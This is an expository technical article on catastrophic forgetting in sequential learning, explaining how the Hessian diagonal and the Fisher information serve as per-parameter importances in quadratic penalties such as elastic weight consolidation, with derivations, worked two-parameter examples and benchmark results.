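# The Hessian diagonal as a measure of parameter importance in sequential learning

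## Learning tasks in sequence, and the curvature of a loss

Sequential learning, or continual learning, is the training of one model on several tasks in turn, without access to the data of earlier tasks. Training a neural network on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned before. The resulting rise in an old task's loss, or fall in its accuracy, is usually called forgetting. One family of remedies holds every parameter near its old value, some more firmly than others. These methods assign each parameter an importance, a number that sets how firmly to hold it. A natural choice is the second derivative of the old task's loss with respect to that parameter. These second derivatives form the diagonal of the Hessian matrix, and many methods use that diagonal or an approximation that takes less computation.

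In 1986 Hinton and colleagues speculated that learning a new task would cause little forgetting, because the many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that simple networks drastically forgot old material after only a little training on new material. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that McCloskey and Cohen described this forgetting as "catastrophic" because they thought it so much worse than human forgetting, and the term is still used.

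### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, each of which sets the strength of the connection between two units. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one raw score per possible label. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Training needs a loss, a single number that is high when the network does badly. The standard loss for classification is the cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss, which is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

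If the examples are independent, the probability of getting every label right is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the summed cross-entropy is minus the log of the probability that the network assigns to the whole set of labels. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood when they treat it as a function of the parameters. The cross-entropy is therefore a negative log-likelihood, and the parameters with the lowest loss make the observed labels most probable. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fishers for Free?* that squared error, the usual loss for predicting quantities, can also be read as a negative log-likelihood. This reading is useful here because every likelihood has a Fisher information matrix, which can often replace the Hessian.

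Gradient descent does the actual training. The gradient g is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter, and each step moves the parameters a small distance against it:

θ ← θ − η g

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and many experiments use Adam, a variant that also rescales the step for each parameter. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, describe the loss as a landscape with one horizontal direction for each parameter. In this picture, training moves downhill into a valley.

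### Why a second task damages the first

Suppose training on task A has ended at the parameters θ_A, near a minimum of A's loss. Task B has a different loss function over the same parameters. The gradient now comes from B's data alone, so nothing prevents the updates that reduce B's loss from increasing A's.

A network trained on tasks in sequence can lose nearly all it learned from the earlier ones. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) trained a small network to distinguish five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair at a time, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. By the end, its accuracy on the first two pairs had dropped to chance (50%). Zenke and Laborieux note that the same kind of network easily learns all ten digits when training mixes them together, so lack of capacity does not explain the drop.

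Most of the evidence about parameter importance comes from a handful of benchmarks, including that experiment. They start with images from MNIST or CIFAR. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. The CIFAR collections contain 32-by-32 colour photographs of objects and animals, in ten classes (CIFAR-10) or a hundred (CIFAR-100).

| Benchmark | What changes between tasks | Output layer |
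|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | A new random rearrangement of the pixels, the same for every image in the task; the ten labels stay | One, common to all tasks |
| Rotated MNIST | The angle of the digits; the ten labels stay | One, common to all tasks |
| Split MNIST | Which two digits to tell apart (five tasks) | Usually one per task |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Which two classes to tell apart (five tasks) | Usually one per task |
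| Split CIFAR-100 | Which ten classes to tell apart (ten tasks) | Usually one per task |

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used the permuted version because every task in it is exactly as hard as ordinary MNIST but needs a different solution. (A network that connects every pixel to every unit has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so scrambling them does not make the task harder.) Rotated tasks are more alike, because close angles give similar pictures. In *CL3*, a paper on lifelong learning, each task rotates the digits by a set angle between 0 and 180 degrees. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), training on the first rotation raised accuracy on it from 9% to 28%, and also raised accuracy on the second, which the network had not yet seen, from 10% to 26%. In a mixed version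 of Split CIFAR, Zenke and colleagues used all of CIFAR-10 as the first task, then five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100 as the later tasks.

Scores on split benchmarks depend heavily on the network's output layer, so they are hard to interpret without knowing which kind was used. With one output layer per task, the network is told at test time which task an image belongs to and only has to choose among that task's classes. With a single layer, it must choose among all the classes it has learned. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) ran Split MNIST both ways. With no protection against forgetting, average accuracy over the five tasks was 84.3% with separate layers and 19.9% with a single layer, which is about what a network would score if it labelled every image as one of the last two digits it had trained on. Elastic weight consolidation,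 the best-known of the methods that hold parameters in place, raised accuracy to 99.1% with separate layers but only to 20.6% with a single layer.

Scores for unprotected training also vary between laboratories. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports 85.4% on Split MNIST with separate layers. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.1% on the same benchmark, with a smaller network and plain gradient descent instead of Adam. On Split CIFAR-10, van de Ven reports 69.5% after training a whole network from scratch, while de Haan and colleagues report 95.5% after freezing a pretrained image network and training only the layers on top. The fair comparison for any protective method is therefore the unprotected run from the same experiment.

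Several methods reduce forgetting. Replay mixes examples of the old tasks, either stored or produced by a generative model, into the new training data. Network expansion adds new units for each task and leaves the old ones unchanged, so the network keeps growing. Quadratic penalties add to task B's loss a term that grows with the squared distance from θ_A, usually with a separate weight for each parameter. They need neither old data nor a larger network, but setting the weights requires knowing the shape of task A's loss around θ_A.

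### Gradient, Hessian and the second-order expansion

If training on A has gone well, the gradient of A's loss is close to zero at θ_A, so the first small step towards B hardly changes that loss, whatever the step's direction. As the parameters move further, the increase in A's loss depends on how quickly the slope changes. This rate of change is the curvature, and it can differ enormously from one direction to another.

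The Hessian H collects the curvature in every direction. It is a square table with one row and one column per parameter, and its entries are the second derivatives of the loss:

H_ij = ∂²L / ∂θ_i ∂θ_j

A diagonal entry H_ii is the rate at which the loss's slope in parameter i changes as that parameter moves and all others stay fixed. An off-diagonal entry H_ij is the rate at which the slope in parameter i changes when a different parameter, j, moves. If H_ij is zero, the two parameters do not interact, at least nearby. Otherwise, the effect of changing one on the loss depends on what happens to the other.

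The second-order Taylor expansion combines slope and curvature into a forecast of the loss after a change δ in the parameters:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + Σ_i g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j

The first sum is what the slope contributes and the double sum is what the curvature contributes. The expansion leaves out terms of third order and above, which shrink faster than the rest as δ shrinks, so it is reliable near the starting point and less so further away. At θ_A the gradient term drops out, and for task A this leaves

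L_A(θ_A + δ) − L_A(θ_A) ≈ ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j

The left-hand side is the rise in A's loss, which is the amount of forgetting. de Haan and colleagues start their analysis of forgetting from the same formula, with the Fisher matrix in place of H.

A network with just two parameters is enough to see what the formula does. Let the loss of task A be

L_A = ½ (100 θ₁² + θ₂²)

The loss has its minimum at θ_A = (0, 0), where it is zero. Its gradient is (100 θ₁, θ₂), and its Hessian has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss surface is a bowl, steep along θ₁ and shallow along θ₂. Moving θ₁ by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5. Moving θ₂ by the same amount raises it by only 0.005, and θ₂ must move by 1 to raise it by 0.5.

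Now give task B a round bowl with its minimum at (1, 1):

L_B = ½ ((θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²)

Gradient descent on B alone ends at (1, 1), where A's loss is 50.5. Training on the sum of the two losses would end near (0.01, 0.5), where A's loss is 0.13, because the steep parameter hardly moves while the shallow one goes halfway. B's loss then falls only from 1 to 0.62, and with two parameters this trade-off is unavoidable. Large networks have more freedom. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that because many different settings of the parameters give the same performance, a good solution for B probably lies close to θ_A.

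In this bowl the off-diagonal entries are zero, so the diagonal contains everything there is to know about its shape. Turn the bowl by 45 degrees and that stops being true. Let the steep direction be the one in which both parameters rise together, and the shallow direction the one in which one rises as the other falls. The Hessian now has 50.5 in both diagonal places and 49.5 in both off-diagonal places. Compare the true rise in loss with the forecast from the diagonal alone:

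| Change in (θ₁, θ₂) | True rise in loss | Forecast from the diagonal alone |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.505 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.01 | 0.505 |

The diagonal gives the exact increase in loss when only one parameter changes. When both change, its estimate can be too low or too high. Here it underestimates the increase by half in the steep direction and overestimates it fiftyfold in the shallow one. It also makes the two parameters look equally important, although the bowl's steep and shallow directions differ as much as before.

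### Why the full matrix is out of reach

Keeping the whole Hessian would avoid such errors, but its size makes this impractical for large networks. A network with n parameters has a Hessian with n² entries, of which n are on the diagonal. For a million parameters, the full matrix has a trillion entries and the diagonal has a million. Because the Hessian is symmetric (H_ij equals H_ji), only about half of its entries need to be stored, but that is still about 500 billion.

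The full Hessian is very large even for toy benchmarks. The network that van de Ven and colleagues used for Split MNIST is very small by present standards, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 units and ten outputs. It has 478,410 parameters, so its Hessian has about 229 billion entries. At four bytes per entry, the full matrix takes more than 900 gigabytes, while the diagonal takes less than two megabytes. The Fisher matrix has as many entries as the Hessian, and Li and colleagues give its size as the reason researchers commonly compute only its diagonal.

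Experiments have used the full matrix only on small networks. To make it feasible to compare a penalty based on the full Fisher matrix with one based on its diagonal, de Haan and colleagues cut their network down to two hidden layers of 64 units. That still left roughly 55,000 parameters and about three billion matrix entries. One compromise for larger networks is the Kronecker-factored approximation, which keeps the interactions within each layer in a compressed form and drops those between layers. The diagonal takes the least storage, adding one number per parameter.

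## From a quadratic model of the old loss to one importance per parameter

A quadratic penalty is a substitute for task A's loss, made from numbers saved at the end of training on A. *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of methods as minimising the sum of B's loss and the second-order Taylor expansion of A's loss at θ_A. The full expansion contains the entire Hessian. Leaving out most of its terms reduces it to one number per parameter, and nearly every omission rests on an assumption.

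### From the expansion to the penalty

As before, δ is the change in the parameters since θ_A. With the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of the Hessian written separately, the expansion of A's loss is

L_A(θ_A + δ) = L_A(θ_A) + Σ_i g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i H_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} H_ij δ_i δ_j + higher-order terms

Dropping the constant L_A(θ_A) requires no assumption, because it is the same for every δ and so does not affect where training on B ends.

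Dropping the gradient term assumes that training on A has converged. Yin and colleagues note that the gradient is usually small by then and that most methods skip the term. Whether it is small enough depends on the curvature. If a parameter has a slope of 0.01 and moves by 0.1, the slope changes the loss by 0.001. With a second derivative of 10, the curvature adds 0.05 and the slope hardly matters. With a second derivative of 0.1, the curvature adds only 0.0005, half of what the slope contributes. The omission therefore matters most for parameters with low curvature, which are also the ones the penalty lets move furthest.

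Convergence also matters because a diagonal entry of the Hessian can be negative away from a minimum. With a negative importance, the penalty would decrease as the parameter moved away from its old value. At a minimum, no diagonal entry is negative, so any change to a single parameter raises A's loss or leaves it the same.

Dropping the higher-order terms assumes that B's solution is close enough to θ_A for the quadratic to hold there. Yin and colleagues admit that this might seem crude, but they cite studies of networks with more parameters than they need, whose loss tends to be almost convex in a reasonable neighbourhood of a minimum.

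The last and strongest assumption is that the off-diagonal entries can be ignored. The predicted increase in the old loss from changing several parameters together is then the sum of the increases from changing each one alone. Staying close to θ_A doesn't reduce the relative error, because the diagonal and off-diagonal terms shrink at the same rate. There is also little reason to expect the off-diagonal entries to be small. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they looked at. The off-diagonal entries are usually dropped because there are so many of them.

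What remains is

L_A(θ_A + δ) − L_A(θ_A) ≈ ½ Σ_i H_ii δ_i²

Each parameter contributes its squared change times half its own second derivative, so H_ii is the importance of parameter i.

### The same sum in network pruning

Le Cun, Denker and Solla derived this sum in *Optimal Brain Damage* in 1989, before it was used against forgetting, to decide which parameters to remove from a trained network. They wanted smaller networks because a network with too many parameters for its training data generalises badly. Deleting each parameter in turn and measuring the loss again would have taken far too long, so they predicted the effect from the Taylor expansion, omitting the same terms. They called the three approximations "extremal" (training has converged), "quadratic" (higher-order terms are negligible) and "diagonal" (the effects of separate deletions add up).

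Deleting parameter k means setting it to zero and keeping it there. The change is therefore δ_k = −θ_k, and the forecast rise in loss is

s_k = ½ H_kk θ_k²

Le Cun and colleagues called this number the parameter's saliency and deleted the parameters with the lowest saliencies. Their test network, which read handwritten and printed digits, had 2,578 free parameters and was trained on about 9,300 examples. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the training loss much less than deleting them in order of size. Deleting them at random raised the loss so much that the curve would not fit on the same plot.

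To check the diagonal forecast, Le Cun and colleagues also compared the sum of the saliencies with the actual rise in loss. The two agreed well for roughly the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the loss rose faster than the forecast. They attributed this to the off-diagonal entries, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the higher-order terms, which matter more once large weights are deleted. By retraining the network after pruning, they could remove about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in performance.

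Protection against forgetting uses the same expansion as pruning but leaves the squared weight out of the importance. Pruning sets a weight to zero, so the size of the change is known in advance. In sequential learning, the change δ_i depends on training on task B and is still unknown when training on task A ends. The importance therefore has to be the increase in loss per unit of squared change, which is H_ii (with the factor of one half outside).

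The two scores can rank parameters in opposite orders. Take one weight with a value of 0.01 and a second derivative of 100, and another with a value of 3 and a second derivative of 0.1. Deleting the small weight raises task A's loss by 0.005 and deleting the large one raises it by 0.45, so pruning should remove the small weight. But if training on task B moves each weight by 0.5, the change in the small weight adds 12.5 to A's loss and the change in the large one adds 0.0125. A weight close to zero can therefore be safe to delete and still need strong protection.

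French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, applied the expansion to forgetting well before the method that made it popular. They added a quadratic model of the old error, with the full Hessian as its matrix, to the error on new patterns. To compute the Hessian without the old data, they fed random inputs through the trained network, took its outputs as the correct answers, and measured the curvature of the error on these pairs. In one test, a network with 32 hidden units learned four patterns and then four others designed to interfere with them. After ordinary training, the network had an average error of 0.80 on the first four and got 10.25% of them right. With the quadratic term, the error was 0.38 and the network got 67.5% right. For larger networks, they suggested using only the diagonal, which Le Cun had already shown how to compute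 efficiently, but they did not test this.

### The same penalty from Bayes' rule

Kirkpatrick and colleagues arrived at a diagonal penalty through Bayesian statistics, where learning produces a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings rather than a single best setting. The prior is this distribution before the data comes in, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the data, so the log posterior is the log prior plus the log likelihood, up to an additive constant.

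With two tasks, the posterior after A serves as the prior for B:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

D_A and D_B are the two datasets. The left-hand side is highest for parameters that suit both tasks. The first term on the right is minus B's loss, summed over B's examples. The second is the log posterior after A, which contains all the information A's data provides about the parameters. The last term does not depend on θ. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote log p(D_B) there by mistake. This does not affect the method, which never uses the term.

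A perfect learner of this kind would not forget, because combining the tasks one at a time gives the same posterior as combining them all at once. For a neural network, though, the exact posterior after A is far too complicated to compute or store. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian. It expands −log p(θ | D_A) to second order around its minimum, θ_A, where the gradient is zero:

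−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j + constant

In this formula, H is the Hessian of the negative log posterior. A distribution whose negative logarithm is quadratic is Gaussian. Here its mean is θ_A and its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, is H. Keeping only the diagonal treats the parameters as independent, each with a variance of 1/H_ii. This assumes that what the data implies about one parameter does not depend on the values of the others. A parameter with an importance of 100 then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one with an importance of 1 has a standard deviation of 1. Importance therefore measures how tightly A's data constrains a parameter.

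So far this is the Taylor derivation in other words. The new information concerns the strength of the penalty. The log posterior adds up one term for every example in A, so its curvature grows with the number of examples, N_A. Huszár approximates the Hessian as N_A times the Fisher information matrix F, which is an average over examples, plus the curvature of the original prior. (The next section explains why F can take the place of the Hessian.) If the original prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, which corresponds to ordinary weight decay, it adds the same constant λ_prior to every diagonal entry. Training on B then means minimising

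−log p(D_B | θ) + ½ Σ_i (N_A F_i + λ_prior)(θ_i − θ_A,i)²

where F_i is the diagonal entry of F for parameter i. Kirkpatrick and colleagues ignore the prior and put an adjustable number, λ, in place of N_A. One consequence of ignoring the prior is that a parameter with F_i = 0 can move any distance without cost, whereas λ_prior would still hold it a little.

If the approximation were exact, λ would equal N_A. Huszár explains that with finite data the Laplace approximation tends to underestimate how spread out the posterior is, and that an adjustable λ gives more control over the result. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, keep the number of examples inside the Hessian, so their multiplier has a natural value of 1. They suggest that a value far from 1 is a sign that the Gaussian fits the posterior badly. In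 their runs on fifty permuted MNIST tasks, a network with a multiplier of 1 learned the latest task well but forgot the first, while one with a multiplier of 100 remembered the first but did worse on the latest. A multiplier of 3 gave the best results on validation data.

The natural value of λ also depends on how the training code defines B's loss. The formula above sums the loss over B's examples. Most code uses the mean, which divides the whole objective by N_B, the number of examples in B, so the natural value becomes N_A / N_B. For two MNIST tasks of 60,000 images each, the natural λ is 60,000 with a summed loss and 1 with a mean loss. Values of λ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define the loss and the Fisher matrix the same way.

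Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives a penalty of this form without using curvature at all. The starting point is a demand that A's loss should stay the same on every old example separately. To first order, the loss on example n changes by g_n · δ, where g_n is the gradient for that example alone. Squaring this change and averaging over the examples gives

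(λ/2) · (1/N_A) Σ_n (g_n · δ)²

The matrix in this expression is the empirical Fisher, which many implementations use in place of F. Its diagonal contains the average squared gradient for each parameter. These averages can be nonzero even at a minimum. If one example has a slope of 3 in some parameter and another has a slope of −3, the mean slope is 0 but the mean squared slope is 9.

Wiest's derivation also shows that an example the network already classifies correctly and with confidence adds almost nothing to the importances, because its gradient is tiny. This is a weakness, since later training can still make the network forget that example. Removing the dependence on the size of each example's gradient raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, an image benchmark, by 2.00 percentage points over standard elastic weight consolidation. This modest gain suggests that the standard importances leave out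 some of what the old task needs.

### The objective, and which parameter moves

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) compare the penalty to springs in *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*. Each spring ties a parameter to its old value, with a stiffness proportional to the parameter's importance. The pull on parameter i is λ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i), which is zero at the start of training on B and grows in proportion to the parameter's distance from its old value. Every parameter can still move, and each comes to rest where the pull of its spring balances the slope of B's loss.

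The method must store two extra numbers for each parameter, its value in θ_A and its importance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues say the running time is linear in both the number of parameters and the number of training examples.

A case with two parameters shows what the importances do. Let A's loss be ½ (100 θ₁² + θ₂²), as in the previous section, so that θ_A = (0, 0) and the importances are 100 and 1. This time let task B depend only on the sum of the parameters:

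L_B = ½ (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)²

Task B's loss starts at 0.5, and every point where θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 solves the task perfectly. B therefore has a range of solutions, though a smaller range than it would have in a large network. B's gradient is the same for both parameters, so B alone gives no reason to move one rather than the other.

| Penalty while training on B | θ₁ | θ₂ | Rise in A's loss | B's remaining loss |
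|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Equal on both, strength 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 11.5 | 0.001 |
| Equal on both, strength 9.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Importances 100 and 1, λ = 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.004 |

Plain gradient descent moves both parameters equally and greatly raises the loss on A. An equal penalty on both parameters shortens the move without changing its direction. A weak penalty barely reduces the damage to A, and one strong enough to protect A leaves two thirds of B's original loss. When the penalty on each parameter is weighted by its importance, θ₂ moves a hundred times as far as θ₁ because it is a hundredth as important. The loss on A then rises by the same amount as under the strong equal penalty, but B's remaining loss is more than eighty times smaller.

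The example is favourable because B has a solution that can be reached almost entirely by changing the unimportant parameter. If B could improve only by changing θ₁, the importances could not resolve the conflict, and λ would just determine which task does worse. Real tasks fall between these cases, so there is usually some trade-off to tune. *GAIN* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to one domain of text after another, reports this trade-off in a test of EWC on small trainable add-ons to GPT-2 Large. Forgetting of the earlier domains was 3.3% at λ = 1,000, −5.3% at 10,000 and −11.7% at 100,000, where a negative figure means that performance on those domains improved. But the model learned each new domain less well as λ rose.

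### The experiments that introduced EWC

Kirkpatrick and colleagues ran the same three-way comparison on permuted MNIST. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units each on three permutations in turn, for twenty passes through the data each. With plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first permutation fell as soon as training on the second began, and kept falling. With an equal penalty on every weight, accuracy on the first permutation fell much less, but the network could no longer learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned each new permutation well and kept its accuracy on the old ones.

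The run with the equal penalty is the most informative of the three because it separates the benefit of the importances from the benefit of just staying near θ_A. Li and colleagues later also found, in three continual-learning set-ups, that the penalty worked significantly less well when they replaced the Fisher diagonal with the same number for every parameter.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, on a longer sequence of permutations. Earlier work had achieved reasonable results on at most two permutations. To strengthen the dropout baseline, they tried fifty combinations of training settings and stopped training early whenever the error on the permutations seen so far began to rise. Dropout still failed on longer sequences, while the error rate with EWC grew only modestly as tasks were added.

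"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also uses the Fisher matrices to check whether different tasks rely on the same weights. It trains a network with six hidden layers on pairs of tasks and measures how much the tasks' Fisher matrices overlap in each layer. When the tasks differed only in an 8-by-8 square of scrambled pixels, the overlap was high throughout the network. When the square was 26 by 26, which covers most of the image, the early layers overlapped much less. The layers near the output still overlapped, which makes sense because both tasks sort images into the same ten digits. So EWC does not simply give each task its own part of the network.

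The journal version of the paper adds a simpler test, in which a linear network with 1,000 weights memorises random patterns one after another. Under plain gradient descent, memory of the first pattern fades slowly until the number of patterns approaches the number of weights, and then collapses exponentially. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that EWC prevents the collapse and retains a larger share of the patterns when the network has just reached capacity, but does worse than plain gradient descent beyond that point. A penalty of this kind can only direct learning into unused capacity, and in this network the importances grow in proportion to the number of patterns, so the weights become steadily harder to change.

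In the most ambitious test, a deep Q-network learned to play Atari games by estimating the future score that each possible move would bring. For each experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten games at random from a pool of nineteen that a separate network could learn to play at human level. The agent played one game for a long stretch, then another, and could return to earlier games. They ran ten sets of games with four random seeds each. A game counted as 0 if the agent played no better than chance and as 1 if it reached human level or above, so the maximum total was 10.

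With plain training, the total stayed below 1, so the agent never had more than about one game's worth of skill at a time. With EWC, it learned to play several games. EWC recomputed the importances at each change of game, using a hundred small batches of recent experience. The penalty had a multiplier of 400 and applied only to games the agent had already played for 20 million frames.

Besides EWC, the Atari agent had a network with about four times as many parameters as the standard one (a few of them specific to each game), a separate store of recent experience for each game, and a component that identified which game was on the screen. That component worked well, since giving the agent the correct game directly improved its performance only modestly. The Atari result therefore shows that a diagonal penalty can work as part of a larger system on hard tasks, but the MNIST comparison is cleaner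 evidence for the importances themselves.

Even with this help, the agent scored lower than ten separate networks, each trained on a single game. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that inaccurate importance estimates were the cause. Their experiments adding noise to a trained agent's weights suggested that the Fisher matrix underestimates the importance of some parameters.

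## Why the Fisher information can stand in for the Hessian

The Taylor and Laplace derivations both weight each squared parameter change by a second derivative, H_ii. EWC instead uses F_i, the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which is an average of squared first derivatives. F_i can still approximate H_ii because, for the usual losses, the Fisher matrix equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which differs from the Hessian only by a remainder that is often small.

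### Two sources of curvature

The parameters of a network determine its raw outputs, and the loss function then compares those outputs with the label. Both steps can add curvature. For one example with loss ℓ and one parameter θ_i, write z_k for output k. Applying the chain rule twice gives

∂²ℓ/∂θ_i² = Σ_k Σ_l s_k s_l (∂²ℓ/∂z_k ∂z_l) + Σ_k e_k (∂²z_k/∂θ_i²)

Here s_k = ∂z_k/∂θ_i is the sensitivity of output k to the parameter, and e_k = ∂ℓ/∂z_k is the slope of the loss with respect to output k. Averaged over all examples, the double sum is G_ii, a diagonal entry of the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix G, and the last sum is the remainder R_ii. The off-diagonal entries split in the same way, so H = G + R.

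With the usual losses, e_k is the output error. For softmax with cross-entropy it is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the network's probability for label k, and y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. For the squared error ½(z − y)² it is z − y. The remainder therefore weights the network's second derivatives by its output errors. G contains no second derivatives of the network and is the Hessian the loss would have if the network were linear in its parameters.

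A network with a single weight w shows how much the remainder can matter. Let the output be z = tanh(w) and the loss be half the squared error. At w = 1, the output is 0.76. If the correct answer is also 0.76, the error is zero and both H and G are 0.18. If the correct answer is 0, G is still 0.18, but the remainder is −0.49, so H is −0.31.

### Why the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix

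To compute the Fisher matrix for one input, draw a label from the network's own predicted probabilities, take the gradient of that label's log-probability, square it, and average over the possible draws. With a softmax output, the derivative of log p_c for a drawn label c is

∂ log p_c / ∂θ_i = s_c − Σ_k p_k s_k

This is the sensitivity of the drawn label's score minus the average sensitivity of all the scores. Squaring it and averaging over c gives a variance:

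F_i = Σ_k p_k s_k² − (Σ_k p_k s_k)²

The second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores are p_k(1 − p_k) for a score with itself and −p_k p_l for two different scores. Substituting these into the double sum for G_ii above gives the same expression as for F_i, so F_i = G_ii. The same argument works for the off-diagonal entries. The equality is exact and holds both before and after training.

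Squared error works the same way if we treat it as the negative log-likelihood of an output with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The derivative of the log-likelihood is (y − z)s. When y comes from the model, the average of (y − z)² is 1, so the Fisher entry is s². The second derivative of ½(z − y)² with respect to z is 1, so the Gauss-Newton entry is also s².

In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) credit the squared-error case to Heskes, the cross-entropy case to Pascanu and Bengio, and a general version to Martens. All three share the condition that the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label. The formulas above meet this condition because y appears only in the errors. The proof in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) uses the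 same condition.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains that F and H are averages of the same second derivatives, but H uses the labels in the data and F uses labels from the model. When the labels come from the model, the expected error is zero for every output, so the remainder averages to zero and only G is left.

### When the remainder vanishes

If the network fits every example perfectly, all the errors are zero and so is the remainder. A perfect fit is a stronger condition than a zero gradient, because at an ordinary minimum the gradients from individual examples can be nonzero and still sum to zero. Kunstner and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between H and G that grows with the total size of the output errors and with the curvature of the network's outputs.

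The errors can also average to zero even when each one is nonzero. Suppose 90% of a group of indistinguishable images have label 1, and the network gives that label a probability of 0.9. Its error in that output is −0.1 on nine images out of ten and 0.9 on the tenth, so the average is zero. Given enough data, a network whose probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels therefore has a small remainder, even if the labels can't all be predicted.

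For many networks, the diagonal of the remainder is zero whatever the errors are. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a kink. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) shows that in a feedforward network of such units, each layer's part of the Hessian equals the corresponding part of G, except at the kinks, where the derivative does not exist. Those parts contain the whole diagonal, so F_i equals H_ii exactly for these networks, even if training stopped early.

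*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* goes further and claims that the whole Hessian coincides with G in ReLU networks. That claim is too broad. A two-weight network from *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) is a counterexample. Its output is w₂ · ReLU(w₁x). Set x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and let the correct answer be 3, so that the error is −1. With squared error, both H and G have 1 and 4 on the diagonal, but G has 2 off the diagonal and H has 1. They differ only off the diagonal because the output is linear in each weight alone but not in the two together. A diagonal penalty happens to keep only the entries on which H and G agree.

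Modern architectures weaken this guarantee, because ReLU units are rarely their only non-linear parts. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives the Hessian of a transformer block, the basic unit of language models. The second derivatives vanish in its ReLU feed-forward layers but not in attention, where a softmax sets how much each position in the text draws on the others. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) also finds that using ReLU units does not guarantee the agreement in networks that normalise their activations or multiply two branches together. In such networks the agreement again depends on the errors being small.

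Hong and colleagues measured the effect of the remainder in small networks with tanh units, whose structure does not make it vanish. They replaced the Hessian step by step with matrices that are easier to compute, ending with a Kronecker-factored approximation, and calculated each step's share of the total error. In an eight-layer network, the step from H to G caused 3.52% of the error after 10 passes through the data, 2.59% after 100 and 0.04% after 1,000.

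When the matrices were used to predict how a network's outputs would change if some training examples were removed, the early mismatch between H and G did more harm than its size suggests. Replacing H with G accounted for 72% of the total drop in prediction quality after 10 passes, but only 5% after 1,000. EWC computes its importances at the end of training on a task, when the mismatch is less of a problem.

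In theory, the remainder should also be small in very wide networks, because their parameters move so little during training that the outputs stay close to linear in them. The experiments don't support this at small sizes. In networks with one hidden layer, the share of the error due to replacing H with G rose from 1.3% with 32 units to 9.2% with 128. The error from this step could still have fallen if the total error fell faster.

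### The three properties EWC relies on

Kirkpatrick and colleagues give three reasons for using the Fisher matrix. It is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, it can be computed from first derivatives alone, and it is positive semi-definite, so the quadratic it defines is never negative.

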